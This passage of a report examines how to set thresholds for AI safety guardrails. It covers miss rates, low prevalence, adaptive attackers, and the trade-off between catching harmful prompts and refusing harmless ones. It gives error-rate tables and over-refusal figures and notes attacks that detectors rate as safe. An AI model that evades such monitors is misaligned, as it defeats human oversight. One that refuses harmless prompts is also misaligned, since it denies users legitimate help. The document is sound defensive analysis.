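Low prevalence is a more serious problem, since coverage counts all prompts equally. If only 0.1% of prompts are harmful, a system could reach 99.9% coverage while missing every attack, and the 10,000 labels would include only about ten attacks. The guarantee holds for changing streams, even ones an adversary chose in advance, but not against attackers who respond to the guard's decisions. An online method for limiting misses would first need a way to find harmful prompts, so an audit would still be necessary.

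### The cost of a stricter threshold

An operator without labeled traffic can lower the threshold as a precaution. If it could show that the total variation distance between curated and real attacks was at most 2 percentage points, calibrating to a 3% miss rate limit on curated attacks would guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% on real ones. If the distance is larger or unknown, lowering the threshold reduces misses by an unknown amount.

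The false alarms it causes are easier to measure. Bista and colleagues published results for three email classifiers at five limits on false positives. The table gives the share of malicious or unwanted emails missed, then the share of legitimate emails flagged.

| False-positive limit | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2% / 0.1% | 96.0% / 0.0% | 43.6% / 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.8% / 0.3% | 27.1% / 0.2% | 43.6% / 0.1% |
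| 1% | 0.5% / 0.6% | 12.5% / 0.8% | 43.6% / 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.1% / 5.2% | 12.5% / 0.8% | 11.3% / 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.0% / 9.7% | 3.0% / 6.0% | 4.7% / 6.7% |

Suppose a guard with Claude's error rates screened a million chatbot prompts, 1,000 of them harmful. Lowering its miss rate from 12.5% to 3.0% would catch 95 more attacks and flag about 52,000 more harmless prompts, or nearly 550 for each extra attack caught. With BERT's error rates, lowering the miss rate from 0.5% to 0.1% would catch only about four more attacks and flag roughly 10,000 more harmless prompts for each one. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack could do and on what happens to flagged prompts. A false alarm does much less harm if it leads to a second, more careful check than if it leads to a refusal.

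Email results may not carry over to chatbots, but *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found a similar trade-off with prompts to a language model. At one setting of its input filter, the system refused 4.0% of 250 harmless prompts and answered 4.6% of 720 unsafe ones. With a filter tuned to refuse at most 10% of harmless prompts, it answered 2.8% of unsafe prompts and refused 14.0% of harmless ones in a held-out part of the data. That part had only about 100 harmless prompts, so chance could explain the refusals above 10%. The harmless prompts were written to look alarming, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

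Lowering the threshold helps most when missed attacks score just below it. It would help little against the attacks that Biswas studied, which the detectors scored as almost certainly safe. To catch those, an operator would have to set the threshold so low that the detector also flagged much of the harmless traffic.
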